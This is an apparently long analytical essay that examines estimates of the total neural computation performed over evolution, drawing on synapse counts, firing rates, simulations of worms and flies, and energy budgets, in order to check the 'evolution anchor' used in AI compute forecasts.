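The average worm population over the history of nervous systems seems to be within a factor of two of Cotra's 10^21. Her estimate of 10^4 FLOP/s per worm is much less secure, because she supports it only with a synapse count. To get a computation rate from that count, we also need to know how often each synapse passes on a signal and how much arithmetic each signal takes.

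### Synapses, signals and operations

The usual method multiplies three numbers:

synapses × signals per synapse per second × FLOP per signal = FLOP/s.

Carlsmith gets his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the human brain by multiplying 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 signals per second at each synapse and 1 to 100 FLOP per signal.

Many earlier estimates assumed that neurons fire about 100 times a second. Some can fire even faster, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for its neurons to average that rate. Carlsmith relies mostly on a 2003 study by Lennie, which used energy costs to estimate an average of 0.16 spikes per second in the human cortex. Choosing every assumption to understate the energy cost of a spike raised the estimate to only 0.94. Electrodes often record higher rates, perhaps because researchers notice active neurons and miss quiet ones. By one estimate, more than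 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

The simplest estimate is one FLOP per signal, because when a spike arrives, the model just adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The numbers don't have to be very precise, since most estimates put the information in a synapse's weight at only a few bits. But in a real neuron the effect of a spike builds up and fades over several milliseconds, and the researcher Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP per signal to reproduce this rise and fall. Ray Kurzweil once allowed 1,000 calculations per signal to capture interactions within dendrites, a figure outside Carlsmith's range.

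All of this assumes that an idle synapse needs no computation. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at regular intervals, whether or not a spike has arrived. At 1,000 updates per synapse per second, simulating a human brain this way would take 10^17 to 10^18 synapse updates a second, compared with 10^13 to 10^15 signals.

Carlsmith's range is meant to cover learning as well as ordinary signalling. He thinks the brain's other ways of sending signals, such as chemicals that spread between cells, may matter for what it does but probably add little arithmetic. A philosopher by training, he consulted more than 30 experts and warns that the ones he reached may have leaned towards low estimates. He also describes an experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor. They could observe everything the chip did, but the methods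 didn't explain how it processed information. If those methods don't work on a chip that engineers fully understand, it is hard to be confident about which details of a neuron can be left out.

Other estimates of this kind range from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second. Their rough agreement is only weak evidence that they are correct, because they all use the same method and differ mainly in the number of synapses and the firing rate.

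### A worm whose neurons mostly don't spike

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the roughly 7,500 synapses in the original *C. elegans* wiring diagram into about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions with muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that let current flow directly between cells. Leaving out the muscle junctions would lower the count by only about a quarter.

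The firing rate is a much bigger problem, because only a few of the worm's 302 neurons seem to fire spikes. Its motor neurons apparently lack the sodium channels that produce ordinary spikes, and their voltage rises and falls smoothly instead. This graded signal has no spikes to count, so a model has to recalculate it at regular intervals, and the number of updates per second replaces the firing rate.

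Cotra's 10^4 FLOP/s allows a little more than one operation per synapse per second. That is too slow even for swimming, in which the worm bends from side to side about twice a second. Updating each synapse ten times a second, at one FLOP per update, would take 7.5 × 10^4 FLOP/s, and updating it a thousand times a second would take 7.5 × 10^6.

There is some weak evidence that slow updates capture much of a worm's neural activity. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds in steps of 0.7 seconds. However, the recordings measured calcium inside the neurons, which changes more slowly than voltage, so a network trained on them could not learn faster signals.

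The wiring diagram also leaves out signals that bypass synapses. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that neurons release and that can act over seconds or hours. Randi and colleagues stimulated individual neurons and measured the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring diagram, partly because of this chemical signalling. These slow signals may not need many updates, but a count based on synapses omits their computation.

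Zanichelli and colleagues report that 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. If worms with such different wiring behave much the same, a simulation probably doesn't have to reproduce every connection.

### The fruit fly's brain and nerve cord

Biologists know the fruit fly's wiring nearly as well as the worm's. In 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, a map of 139,255 neurons and about 5 × 10^7 synapses in one female's brain. *Scientists have traced all 54.5 million connections in a fruit fly's brain* (Science News, 2024) gives a more precise count. Software traced the neurons through electron microscope images, and people then spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes.

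A fly also has a nerve cord, which works much like our spinal cord. In 2025 Berg and colleagues released a map of a male's whole central nervous system, with about 166,000 neurons. An earlier map of a female's nerve cord contains about 45 million synapses. Adding those synapses to the ones in the FlyWire brain gives about 10^8 for a whole fly, though the counts come from different animals.

Fly neurons fire at very different rates. Some sensory neurons fire once or twice a second without a stimulus, and others exceed 200 spikes a second in response to one. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate from the brain's oxygen use that the average rate is at most about 4 spikes per second. The true average is probably lower, because they assume that all of the brain's energy goes to spikes and none to synapses or to keeping neurons ready to fire. One signal per synapse per second is a reasonable guess,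 and at one FLOP per signal a fly performs about 10^8 FLOP/s.

### Fish

The larval zebrafish is the best-studied small vertebrate because its brain is transparent. Five days after fertilisation it has about 100,000 neurons, fewer than a fruit fly. An adult has about 10 million, which is twice what Ray assumed for a typical fish.

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the fish larva's synapses. Vishwanathan and colleagues reconstructed a small piece of the brainstem with about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses, or 25 per neuron. This is almost certainly too low for the whole brain, since many of a neuron's connections would be with cells outside the piece. A cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex has about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, or nearly 4,400 per neuron, which is probably too high for a fish larva. The geometric mean of these two ratios is about 330 synapses per neuron,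 close to the figure for a fly's brain. At that ratio, the larva has about 3 × 10^7 synapses and the adult about 3 × 10^9, though either number could be wrong by a factor of ten.

The recorded firing rates are compatible with an average near one spike per second. Neurons that carry signals from the cerebellum fire about 4 times a second, and some sensory neurons about 9 times. Other neurons are mostly silent while the fish is at rest.

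### Mites, springtails and other tiny arthropods

Tomasik only extrapolated his figure of 5,800 neurons for a springtail from body size, but a fruit fly larva offers a rough comparison. Popular Science's *Scientists mapped every neuron of an adult animal’s brain for the first time* reports around 3,000 neurons in the larva's brain, while Zanichelli and colleagues report about 10,000. On either count, an insect can crawl, feed and learn with a brain of about the size Tomasik guessed.

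*C. elegans* has 25 synapses per neuron, and an adult fly has about 600, counting the nerve cord. A springtail is probably in between. With 100 per neuron, it would have about 6 × 10^5 synapses, eighty times as many as a nematode. There are also about eighty nematodes for every soil arthropod, so by a simple synapse count the two groups perform about the same amount of computation.

Some nervous systems are much smaller still. The parasite *Intoshia variabili* has only four to six neurons.

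### Three levels of detail

The table below gives estimates for each animal under three kinds of model. The amounts of computation assumed per neuron and per synapse are rough, and other reasonable choices would change many entries by a factor of ten.

The synapse count allows one FLOP per synapse per second.

The spiking model uses 10^4 FLOP/s for each neuron, plus 40 FLOP per signal, with each synapse carrying one signal per second. Zanichelli and colleagues give 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond for a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple model in which voltage builds up, leaks away, and resets after a spike. The worm's signals are graded, so its estimate instead uses one FLOP for each of its 7,500 synapses, 1,000 times a second.

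The detailed model divides each neuron into five compartments and simulates the flow of ions in each, at about 10^6 FLOP/s per compartment. It also updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, at ten FLOP per update. The estimate of ten FLOP comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's work on brain emulation. Carlsmith points out that their inputs for a spiking network seem to give 10^19 FLOP/s for a human brain, ten times the published figure of 10^18 that AI Impacts repeats.

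For the fruit fly, the calculations are:

Synapse count: 10^8 synapses × 1 FLOP/s = 10^8 FLOP/s

Spiking: (1.66 × 10^5 neurons × 10^4) + (10^8 synapses × 40) ≈ 6 × 10^9 FLOP/s

Detailed: (1.66 × 10^5 neurons × 5 × 10^6) + (10^8 synapses × 10^5) ≈ 10^13 FLOP/s

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Low: synapse count (FLOP/s) | Middle: spiking model (FLOP/s) | High: detailed model (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
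| *C. elegans* | 302 | 7,500 | 8 × 10^3 | 10^7 | 2 × 10^9 |
| Springtail or mite | 5,800 | 6 × 10^5 | 6 × 10^5 | 8 × 10^7 | 9 × 10^10 |
| Fruit fly | 1.66 × 10^5 | 10^8 | 10^8 | 6 × 10^9 | 10^13 |
| Zebrafish larva | 10^5 | 3 × 10^7 | 3 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^9 | 4 × 10^12 |
| Adult zebrafish | 10^7 | 3 × 10^9 | 3 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^14 |
| Human | 10^11 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 5 × 10^15 to 4 × 10^16 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

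The human row is a check on the assumptions. The spiking model falls within Carlsmith's range. The detailed model is consistent with a separate calculation by Zanichelli and colleagues, who also used five compartments per neuron. They conclude that simulating a human brain would take a computer about as powerful as xAI's original Colossus cluster, which could in theory perform more than 10^20 low-precision FLOP/s.

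Cotra's estimate of 10^4 FLOP/s for a worm is close to the worm's synapse count and about a thousandth of the figure for the middle model. A worm's signals may change slowly enough for a model to update every 10 milliseconds instead of every millisecond, which would lower the middle figure to 10^6 FLOP/s. Her estimate still looks too low for a model that has to reproduce the worm's movements, unless someone finds a way to produce the same behaviour with much less computation.

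The detailed model isn't an upper limit. Some researchers think realistic neurons may need hundreds of compartments. The model also leaves out neuropeptides and the long-term changes in synapses that store memories.

### What simulated worms and flies can do

Current simulations of worms and flies each reproduce only a few behaviours, so the amount of computation they use doesn't yet show how much would be enough to simulate a whole animal.

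OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, combines a model of the worm's nervous system with a model of its body. The simulated worm can crawl, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, signals travel only from the neurons to the body, so the worm can't sense the effects of its own movements. It doesn't follow chemical or temperature gradients, and it doesn't learn. The modellers had no measurements from the worm for many ion channels, so they used values from other species.

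BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does send sensory information back to the neurons. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons, using 14 types of ion channel and dividing each neuron into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, much as a real one does. When the researchers removed the neurons' branches or the connections between neurons, it had trouble moving forward. They haven't yet extended the model to the whole nervous system or to other behaviours.

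The most complete fly model uses much simpler neurons. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues built a leaky integrate-and-fire network from more than 127,000 FlyWire neurons and their 50 million connections. They adjusted only one number, which sets the strength of every synapse. They chose it so that strongly activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would make a motor neuron that extends the mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

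They then activated or silenced neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies, mostly involving feeding and the grooming of antennae. The model was right in 91% of 164 cases. This is good evidence that simple neurons with accurate wiring can capture some circuits. However, Shiu and colleagues tested it mainly on circuits that biologists already understood well. The model has no body and doesn't learn, and its neurons are completely silent until someone activates them. (Shiu is also an author of *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which reports this result.)

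Other groups have worked on the fly's vision or its body. Lappalainen and colleagues trained a model of about 45,000 neurons in the visual system to detect motion, and its individual neurons came to respond to the same directions of movement as in real flies. They modelled these neurons as non-spiking, so the problem of counting graded signals arises in flies as well as worms. NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body, can walk, groom, follow a scent and avoid obstacles. Its developers connected it to Lappalainen's visual model so that it could follow another fly, but much simpler controllers handle the rest of its behaviour. Vaxenburg and colleagues built a simulated body that walks and flies realistically, controlled by an artificial neural network that doesn't copy the fly's wiring.

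Ordinary consumer hardware is enough for worm models, and a single graphics processor can simulate an insect's whole nervous system. At 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond each, the neurons in Shiu's model need 5 × 10^8 to 5 × 10^9 FLOP/s, not counting the synapses. Carlsmith gives about 10^14 FLOP/s for Nvidia's V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 at the time of his report. This speed is ten times the table's highest figure for a fly.

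Other methods need less computation. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) used an Intel chip from a family designed to compute only when a spike occurs. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that such event-driven methods can reduce the computation by a few orders of magnitude, though they help less when many neurons are active at once.

The main obstacle is a lack of measurements. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each synapse acts or how each neuron responds to its inputs. Until someone has measured these properties throughout a small nervous system, modellers can't easily tell whether a simulation fails because the model is too simple or because its parameter values are wrong. The failures of worm simulations are therefore weak evidence that a worm needs more FLOP/s than the models used.

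### Does a synapse cost the same in every animal?

Cotra assumes that a worm's synapse and a human's need about the same amount of computation. This is a reasonable starting point for the synapse itself. A human synapse may carry only one signal every few seconds, while a worm's graded synapse transmits continuously, so there is no obvious reason to assign more computation to the human synapse. The worm's chemistry isn't especially simple either, since its synapses have about half as many proteins on the receiving side as a mammal's.

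The assumption fails when a simulated neuron needs some arithmetic to update its voltage however many synapses it has. A human neuron spreads this arithmetic over 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, but a worm neuron has only about 25. In the spiking model, the total is about 1,400 FLOP/s per synapse for the worm, 57 for the fly and 40 to 50 for a human. Cotra's method would then understate a worm's computation relative to a human's by a factor of about thirty. In the detailed model, where synapses account for most of the computation in large brains, the difference is only about threefold.

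These ratios depend on how often the worm's neurons and synapses need updating. With updates every 10 milliseconds, the worm's figure would fall to about 140 FLOP/s per synapse, three times the human figure. Assuming the same FLOP/s per synapse across species is therefore acceptable for a rough comparison. The choice of model matters far more, since it changes every animal's figure in the table by a factor of about 100,000.

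### Sleep, cold and youth

The figures in the table describe active adults, usually at a comfortable laboratory temperature, but the average animal in a tally spends much of its life in other conditions.

*C. elegans* enters a sleep-like state when it moults, and becomes inactive when stressed, starved or full. Zebrafish larvae stay still at night. Neurons may remain active when an animal isn't moving, so sleep probably reduces computation by less than it reduces movement. If an animal slept half the time and its neurons sent half as many signals while it slept, the average signal rate would fall by a quarter.

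Dormancy can last much longer. A young *C. elegans* without enough food can stop developing and survive for months in a resistant form called a dauer larva. Many soil animals also survive freezing or drying out, with little or no neural activity until conditions improve.

Cold may matter more than sleep, because so many nematodes live in tundra, northern forests and the deep sea. As a rule of thumb, biological processes slow by a factor of two or three for every 10 °C drop in temperature. A worm at 5 °C would run at a third to a fifth of the speed of one at 20 °C, and a model could update it proportionally less often. Species that evolved in cold places probably compensate for some of this slowdown. If a typical nematode were dormant half the time and otherwise ran at a third of the laboratory rate, its average computation would be a sixth of the table's figure.

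Age could matter even more for fish and insects. An adult zebrafish has a hundred times as many neurons as a five-day-old larva, and an adult fly's brain has 14 to 46 times as many as a larva's, depending on which larval count is right. If most of the animals in a field count are young, multiplying their number by an adult's FLOP/s could overstate the group's computation by a factor of ten or more.

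## Energy budgets as a check on the tally

Multiplying the number of animals by FLOP/s per animal can give a total that would take more energy than any ecosystem could supply. Neurons use energy to send signals and to reset themselves afterwards, and animals get that energy from food. The food supply therefore limits how much computation all nervous systems together can have done, however high the estimated number of worms or synapses.

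To turn this into a limit in FLOP, we need to know how much energy was available and how much computation neurons performed per joule. The energy is fairly easy to estimate, but the computation per joule is not.

### The least energy a computation can use

The Landauer limit is the least energy that erasing one bit of information can cost at a given temperature:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. Erasing a bit means destroying the record of its value, for example by resetting a memory cell to zero whatever it held before, and this must release some heat. At 300 K, a warm room, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid the limit, but ordinary computers erase bits constantly.

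The researcher Ege Erdil applied this limit to the whole Earth. As Ahuja and Schmidt report his calculation, he starts with 4 × 10^24 joules a year, which is about how much sunlight the Earth absorbs. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of empty space, that would pay for about 10^47 erasures a year. He then makes four reductions:

| Reason for the reduction | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| The Earth's surface is at about 300 K, not 3 K | 2 |
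| One FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures | 2 to 3 |
| Real physical systems use far more energy than the limit | 4 to 5 |
| Most of the Earth's energy does not go into evolution | 2 to 3 |

Erdil's reductions add up to between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude, which leaves 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP a year. He uses 10^36, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. This is towards the high end of the range, which is reasonable for an upper bound. In his post *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, he describes 10^45 as big enough to be safe.

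The third reduction depends on how far brains are from the Landauer limit. A commenter on Erdil's post argues that the simple formula overstates the gap. A reliable digital switch needs about 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, more than 50 times the minimum at room temperature, and any useful computer also spends energy moving signals along its wires. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argues that this commenter's longer analysis of brain efficiency is flawed.

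The tally doesn't depend on who is right, because we can use the brain's energy consumption. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so at 10^15 FLOP/s it performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. If each FLOP took 100 to 1,000 erasures, the Landauer limit would allow 3.5 × 10^17 to 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP per joule. The gap is four to five orders of magnitude, the same as Erdil's allowance.

His last reduction is much too small for a count of nervous systems. It leaves 0.1 to 1% of the absorbed sunlight, but all the food that plants and algae produce contains only about 0.1% of that sunlight's energy, and nervous systems use a small part of the energy in that food.

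### Using the energy efficiency of a human

Ahuja and Schmidt replace the Landauer limit with the energy a person uses per FLOP. Their "brain energy" approach counts only the energy the brain uses, while their "caloric" approach counts everything a person eats, which raises the energy per FLOP about fivefold. They also calculate a version with the Landauer limit for comparison.

| Approach | Lower estimate (FLOP) | Best guess (FLOP) | Upper limit (FLOP) |
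|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit | 6 × 10^35 | 6 × 10^41 | 6 × 10^46 |
| Brain energy | 2 × 10^36 | 9 × 10^37 | 6 × 10^40 |
| Caloric | 2 × 10^35 | 2 × 10^37 | 2 × 10^40 |

Both new upper limits are below Cotra's 10^41 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt conclude that someone who accepts their method could lower the evolution anchor to about 2 × 10^40 FLOP.

Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the energy in the system by the energy each FLOP costs. The results depend heavily on how much of the Earth's sunlight counts as energy in the system. Working backwards from the best guesses gives the share. The Earth receives an average of 340 watts of sunlight per square metre over 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, so the calculation for all of it is:

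1.73 × 10^17 W × 10^16 seconds × 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule = 8.67 × 10^46 FLOP.

Their unrounded best guess is 8.67 × 10^37, exactly a billionth of this. The same share reproduces their caloric best guess if a person eats 2,000 kilocalories a day, and their Landauer best guess if each FLOP takes 1,000 erasures. They therefore almost certainly assumed that a billionth of the sunlight reaching the Earth went into computation. Their upper limit for the brain energy approach would need about 700 times that share at the same efficiency, or less if the brain is more efficient.

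Ahuja and Schmidt's best guess is that all nervous systems together use about a billionth of the energy in the Earth's sunlight, or 170 megawatts. That is enough to run fewer than nine million human brains, roughly the human population before farming, with nothing left for other animals. On a low estimate, the world's fish weigh about 5 × 10^12 kilograms, and measurements in *The global ocean size spectrum from bacteria to whales* suggest that an active fish uses around 0.6 watts per kilogram. If fish spend only 1% of this on their brains, those brains use more than a hundred times Ahuja and Schmidt's figure for all nervous systems.

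The upper limits are also too low to be reliable. 6 × 10^40 FLOP spread over 10^16 seconds is 6 × 10^24 FLOP/s, which is less than the combined rate of all human brains alive today, assuming 10^15 FLOP/s each. Billions of people have existed for only a tiny fraction of that time, but an upper limit for all animals shouldn't be so close to the figure for one species.

Ahuja and Schmidt argue that their method gives an upper bound because a human gets more FLOP from a joule than the Earth gets from an average joule of sunlight. This is a good reason to believe that evolution performed less than 8.67 × 10^46 FLOP, the figure they get by assuming that all sunlight is used as efficiently as the brain uses energy. But it doesn't justify cutting that figure by a factor of a million or a billion. Doing that would require evidence about how much energy animals use. Their results are therefore not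 a good reason to lower Cotra's estimate.

### Starting from food

We can get a better estimate by starting from the food supply. Plants, algae and some bacteria capture energy from sunlight and use part of it themselves. The rest, called net primary production, feeds nearly all animals, fungi and other microbes. *Primary Production of the Biosphere* estimates it at 104.9 billion tonnes of carbon a year, about half on land and half in the ocean. Sugar contains about 39 kilojoules per gram of carbon, so this is a continuous supply of about 1.3 × 10^14 watts.

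BioNumbers' *Global primary productivity* quotes a plant physiology textbook that puts primary production at ten times the world's annual energy consumption. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) puts current human energy use at about 2 × 10^13 watts, so ten times that would be 2 × 10^14 watts. People used less energy when the older textbook appeared, so the two figures agree well.

It seems reasonable to assume that animals use about 10% of this food. Living animals contain about two billion tonnes of carbon, an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of five. If carbon makes up 15% of their live weight, they weigh about 1.3 × 10^13 kilograms. If they used energy at the resting rate for fish, they would use about 3% of primary production, and at the maximum rate about 12%. But many animals are smaller or warmer than the fish in these measurements and use more energy per kilogram.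 *The Small and the Big* gives a typical rate of a few watts per kilogram across very different kinds of organism. At three watts per kilogram, animals would use about 30%.

The share of an animal's energy that goes to its nervous system is mostly a guess. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, but humans have unusually large brains. With 5% for the average animal and a human brain's efficiency, the estimate is:

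Energy for animals: 1.3 × 10^14 W × 10% = 1.3 × 10^13 W

Energy for nervous systems: 1.3 × 10^13 W × 5% = 6.5 × 10^11 W

Computation: 6.5 × 10^11 W × 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP/s

Over 600 million years: 3 × 10^25 FLOP/s × 1.9 × 10^16 seconds ≈ 6 × 10^41 FLOP

This is about three times the total from Cotra's inputs when her time period isn't rounded down, which is good agreement given how rough the percentages are.

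A more cautious upper limit would assume that animals eat everything and that all of them spend a fifth of their energy on their brains, as humans do. That gives about 2 × 10^43 FLOP, but this limit still depends on the brain's efficiency. Sharma gives a range of 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, based on 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s for a human brain. Using the top of that range would make every result here a hundred times larger.

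The Santa Fe Institute says the biosphere computes orders of magnitude more efficiently than supercomputers, relative to the sunlight it receives. By the estimate above, nervous systems perform only about 2 × 10^8 FLOP per joule of sunlight, while Sharma gives 5.9 × 10^10 FLOP per joule of electricity for the supercomputer El Capitan. The Institute must therefore be counting a great deal of computation in cells other than neurons.

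### A separate check on worms

Soil nematodes allow a check that doesn't rely on the 10% figure. Van den Hoogen and colleagues attribute 2.2% of the carbon that soils release to these worms. If soils release roughly as much carbon as land plants add through primary production, the worms' share is about 1% of the world's food supply, or 1.4 × 10^12 watts. Divided among 4.4 × 10^20 worms, that is about three billionths of a watt each.

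If a worm spends 5% of this on its nervous system, Cotra's 10^4 FLOP/s works out to about 6 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, almost the same as a human brain at 10^15 FLOP/s. The 5% is a guess, so the close match is partly luck. But it suggests that we can treat worm and human synapses alike without assuming that worms are far more or less efficient than people.

### Could 10^25 neurons find enough to eat?

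Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 10^25 living neurons is far too high for the available energy if each neuron uses as much power as a human one. A human neuron uses about 2 × 10^-10 watts, so 10^25 of them would need 2 × 10^15 watts, fifteen times what the entire food supply provides.

But insect neurons are much smaller. A fruit fly weighs about a milligram, so at three watts per kilogram it uses about three millionths of a watt. If 5% of that goes to its 166,000 neurons, each uses about 9 × 10^-13 watts, less than a two-hundredth of what a human neuron uses. At that rate, 10^25 neurons would need only about 7% of the food supply.

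The difficulty is that these neurons belong to bodies that also need energy. The table divides each animal's total energy use by its number of neurons, then multiplies by the number of neurons in the world. It compares Shulman and Bostrom's figure with Ray's more careful count of 3 × 10^23 to 10^24.

| If every neuron came with its share of | Watts per neuron, including the body | Food needed for 10^25 neurons | Food needed for 3 × 10^23 to 10^24 neurons |
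|---|---|---|---|
| a nematode | 10^-11 | 80% of primary production | 2 to 8% |
| a fruit fly | 2 × 10^-11 | 140% | 4 to 14% |
| a human | 10^-9 | 7,500% | 220 to 750% |

Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons would leave only a fifth of the food for bacteria and fungi, even if all the neurons were in nematodes. If they were all in fruit flies, there wouldn't be enough food. The figure can still serve as an upper limit, but it is a poor estimate of how many neurons there are. Ray's count fits comfortably within the food supply if most neurons belong to small animals.

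### Food in the past

These calculations assume the food supply was always as large as it is today. If the ocean was always as productive as it is now, removing land production from the first 200 million years of Cotra's period lowers the total by a sixth.

*The geologic history of primary productivity* (2023) estimates that living things have fixed 10^11 to 10^12 billion tonnes of carbon since life began, before subtracting what they used themselves. Today they fix about 250 billion tonnes a year by the same measure. At that rate, the 600 million years since the first neurons would account for 1.5 × 10^11 billion tonnes, which is more than the low estimate for all of history. If the low estimate is right, average production since the first neurons was at most two-thirds of today's, but the high estimate is too large to set a useful limit.

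Animals of a given body mass probably didn't need much less energy in the past than they do now. *Life's Energy and Information* finds no evidence that energy use per kilogram changed systematically on a large scale as life evolved. Uncertainty about how much animals ate in the past therefore matters less than uncertainty about how much energy goes to nervous systems now.

### Why a simulation could need more

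An animal's energy budget limits how many signals its neurons can send, but not how much arithmetic a computer needs to reproduce them. The estimates above convert energy into FLOP using 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain, so they already assume that a fairly simple model is enough. A more detailed model would need more FLOP to represent the same neural activity, with no change in the energy the animal uses.

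At 20 watts, a brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second under the Landauer limit. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for simulating a brain molecule by molecule is 10^43 FLOP/s, more than 10^21 times that number. A computer would need those operations to calculate where the molecules go, arithmetic that the molecules themselves don't perform as they move.

In his report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith still uses the Landauer limit to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to match a brain, an approach he calls the "limit method". The idea is that a computer that only had to match the brain's abilities might need no more operations than the brain has energy for. This is plausible for an ideal program, but nobody knows how to write one. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, who studies the thermodynamics of computation, told Carlsmith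 that the brain's enormous energy costs suggest evolution has highly optimised its efficiency, and that we are "basically clueless" about how its computation works.

The spiking model in the previous section needs about 10^7 FLOP/s for a nematode, or 6 × 10^16 FLOP for each joule the worm's nervous system uses. That would make worms 30 to 250 times as efficient as humans under the same kind of model. A more likely explanation is that the model updates every synapse a thousand times a second, and most of those updates correspond to little or no extra energy use by the worm.

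Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. Sharma assumes that present hardware sustains about 10^12 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, performing 3 × 10^25 FLOP/s would take about 3 × 10^13 watts, roughly fifty times what the nervous systems use and more than humanity's current total energy consumption. Performing the full 6 × 10^41 FLOP would take as much energy as the world would consume in about a billion years at its current rate.

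## Should only human ancestors count?

The world's food supply could have supported nervous systems that performed 10^41 FLOP or more, but very few of those nervous systems belonged to our ancestors. Counting only ancestral populations lowers the total by four to six orders of magnitude, and counting only one ancestor at a time lowers it by nearly twelve.

### What the estimates claim to count

Cotra defines her anchor by "all animal brains", but attributes the resulting 10^25 FLOP per second to "our ancestors". These are different groups. Nematodes, for example, are our distant cousins, not our ancestors. Our last common ancestor with them was probably also a small worm-like animal, but it lived more than 560 million years ago. If the 10^21 animals in her formula were our ancestors, our ancestral population would have been about as large as the world's nematode population.

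Shulman and Bostrom's estimate has the same problem. They describe their total as the neural computation in "our evolutionary past", but they calculate it from insects and then multiply by ten to account for copepods, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals. Few of these animals were our ancestors. They mention humans before farming only for contrast.

Ahuja and Schmidt state more clearly that the evolution anchor assumes the brain activity of every organism with neurons measures what it took to develop human intelligence. Some of the criticisms they collect are that brain activity alone is not enough, because the animals' surroundings matter too, but none is about including animals that weren't our ancestors. Neither Cotra, nor Shulman and Bostrom, nor Ahuja and Schmidt calculate what a narrower count would give, so the narrow totals below are new calculations based on some very rough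 guesses.

### One ancestor at a time

A single-line count needs no population figures. For about the last 2 million years, most of the history of our genus, *Homo*, each ancestor in the line had a brain fairly similar to ours. At 10^15 FLOP/s, this part of the line performed:

6.3 × 10^13 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 6 × 10^28 FLOP

This figure is slightly too high, because the earliest members of *Homo* had brains about half the size of ours. The table extends the line back to the first neurons, using a starting date of 600 million years ago.

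| Ancestors | Millions of years ago | FLOP/s for one animal | Total FLOP along one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo* | 2 to 0 | 10^15 | 6 × 10^28 |
| Apes and monkeys | 40 to 2 | 10^14 | 10^29 |
| Earlier mammals | 200 to 40 | 10^12 | 5 × 10^27 |
| Fish and early land vertebrates | 500 to 200 | 3 × 10^9 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Worm-like animals | 600 to 500 | 10^4 | 3 × 10^19 |
| All | 600 to 0 | | 2 × 10^29 |

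The rates for apes, monkeys and earlier mammals come from scaling down the human figure. A chimpanzee has about a third as many neurons as a human, a macaque has less than a tenth, and a mouse has about a thousandth. An adult zebrafish represents all the vertebrates before mammals, and the worm's rate is Cotra's.

About 97% of the total comes from the last 40 million years, a fifteenth of the period. The worm-like ancestors add almost nothing to it, since a human brain performs as much computation in nine hours as that part of the line did in 100 million years.

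The computation in the whole ancestral line comes to only about 400 times that of the largest training run with a published estimate as of September 2025. But the line includes only animals that had offspring, and natural selection also depends on those that didn't, so this ratio doesn't show that human-level AI is close. An animal that starves because it can't remember where it found food is part of the selection for better memory, and its brain was computing too.

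A single line of descent doesn't include all our ancestors. Everyone has two parents, four grandparents and eight great-grandparents. Thirty generations back, the family tree has about a billion places, more than the number of people alive then, so the same people must fill many of them. In the simplest models, where the population stays constant and people have children at random, about 80% of the people in a distant generation are ancestors of everyone alive now, and the other 20% have no living descendants.

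Leaving out that 20% would hardly change the total. In real populations the share without descendants is larger, partly because many children die young, but a child who dies at two contributes only two years of computation. Counting the whole population makes more sense.

### What genomes show about population size

Nobody knows how many of our ancestors were alive at once, but geneticists can use DNA to estimate a related quantity, the effective population size. This is how large an idealised population, in which everyone has the same chance of having children, would have to be to show as much random genetic change as the real one.

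The usual method compares two copies of the same stretch of DNA. An idealised population of N_e people has 2N_e copies of each stretch, since everyone has one from each parent. In every generation back, there is a 1 in 2N_e chance that two copies came from the same parental copy, so on average they trace back to a shared original 2N_e generations ago. Since then, both have been accumulating mutations. If μ is the chance of a mutation at one position in one generation, the share of positions at which they now differ, π, is

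π = 2 × 2N_e × μ = 4N_e × μ.

Two copies of human DNA differ at about one position in a thousand. With a mutation rate of 1.25 × 10^-8, this gives:

N_e = 0.001 ÷ (4 × 1.25 × 10^-8) = 20,000

Older estimates of the mutation rate were about twice as high, which is where the common textbook figure of 10,000 comes from.

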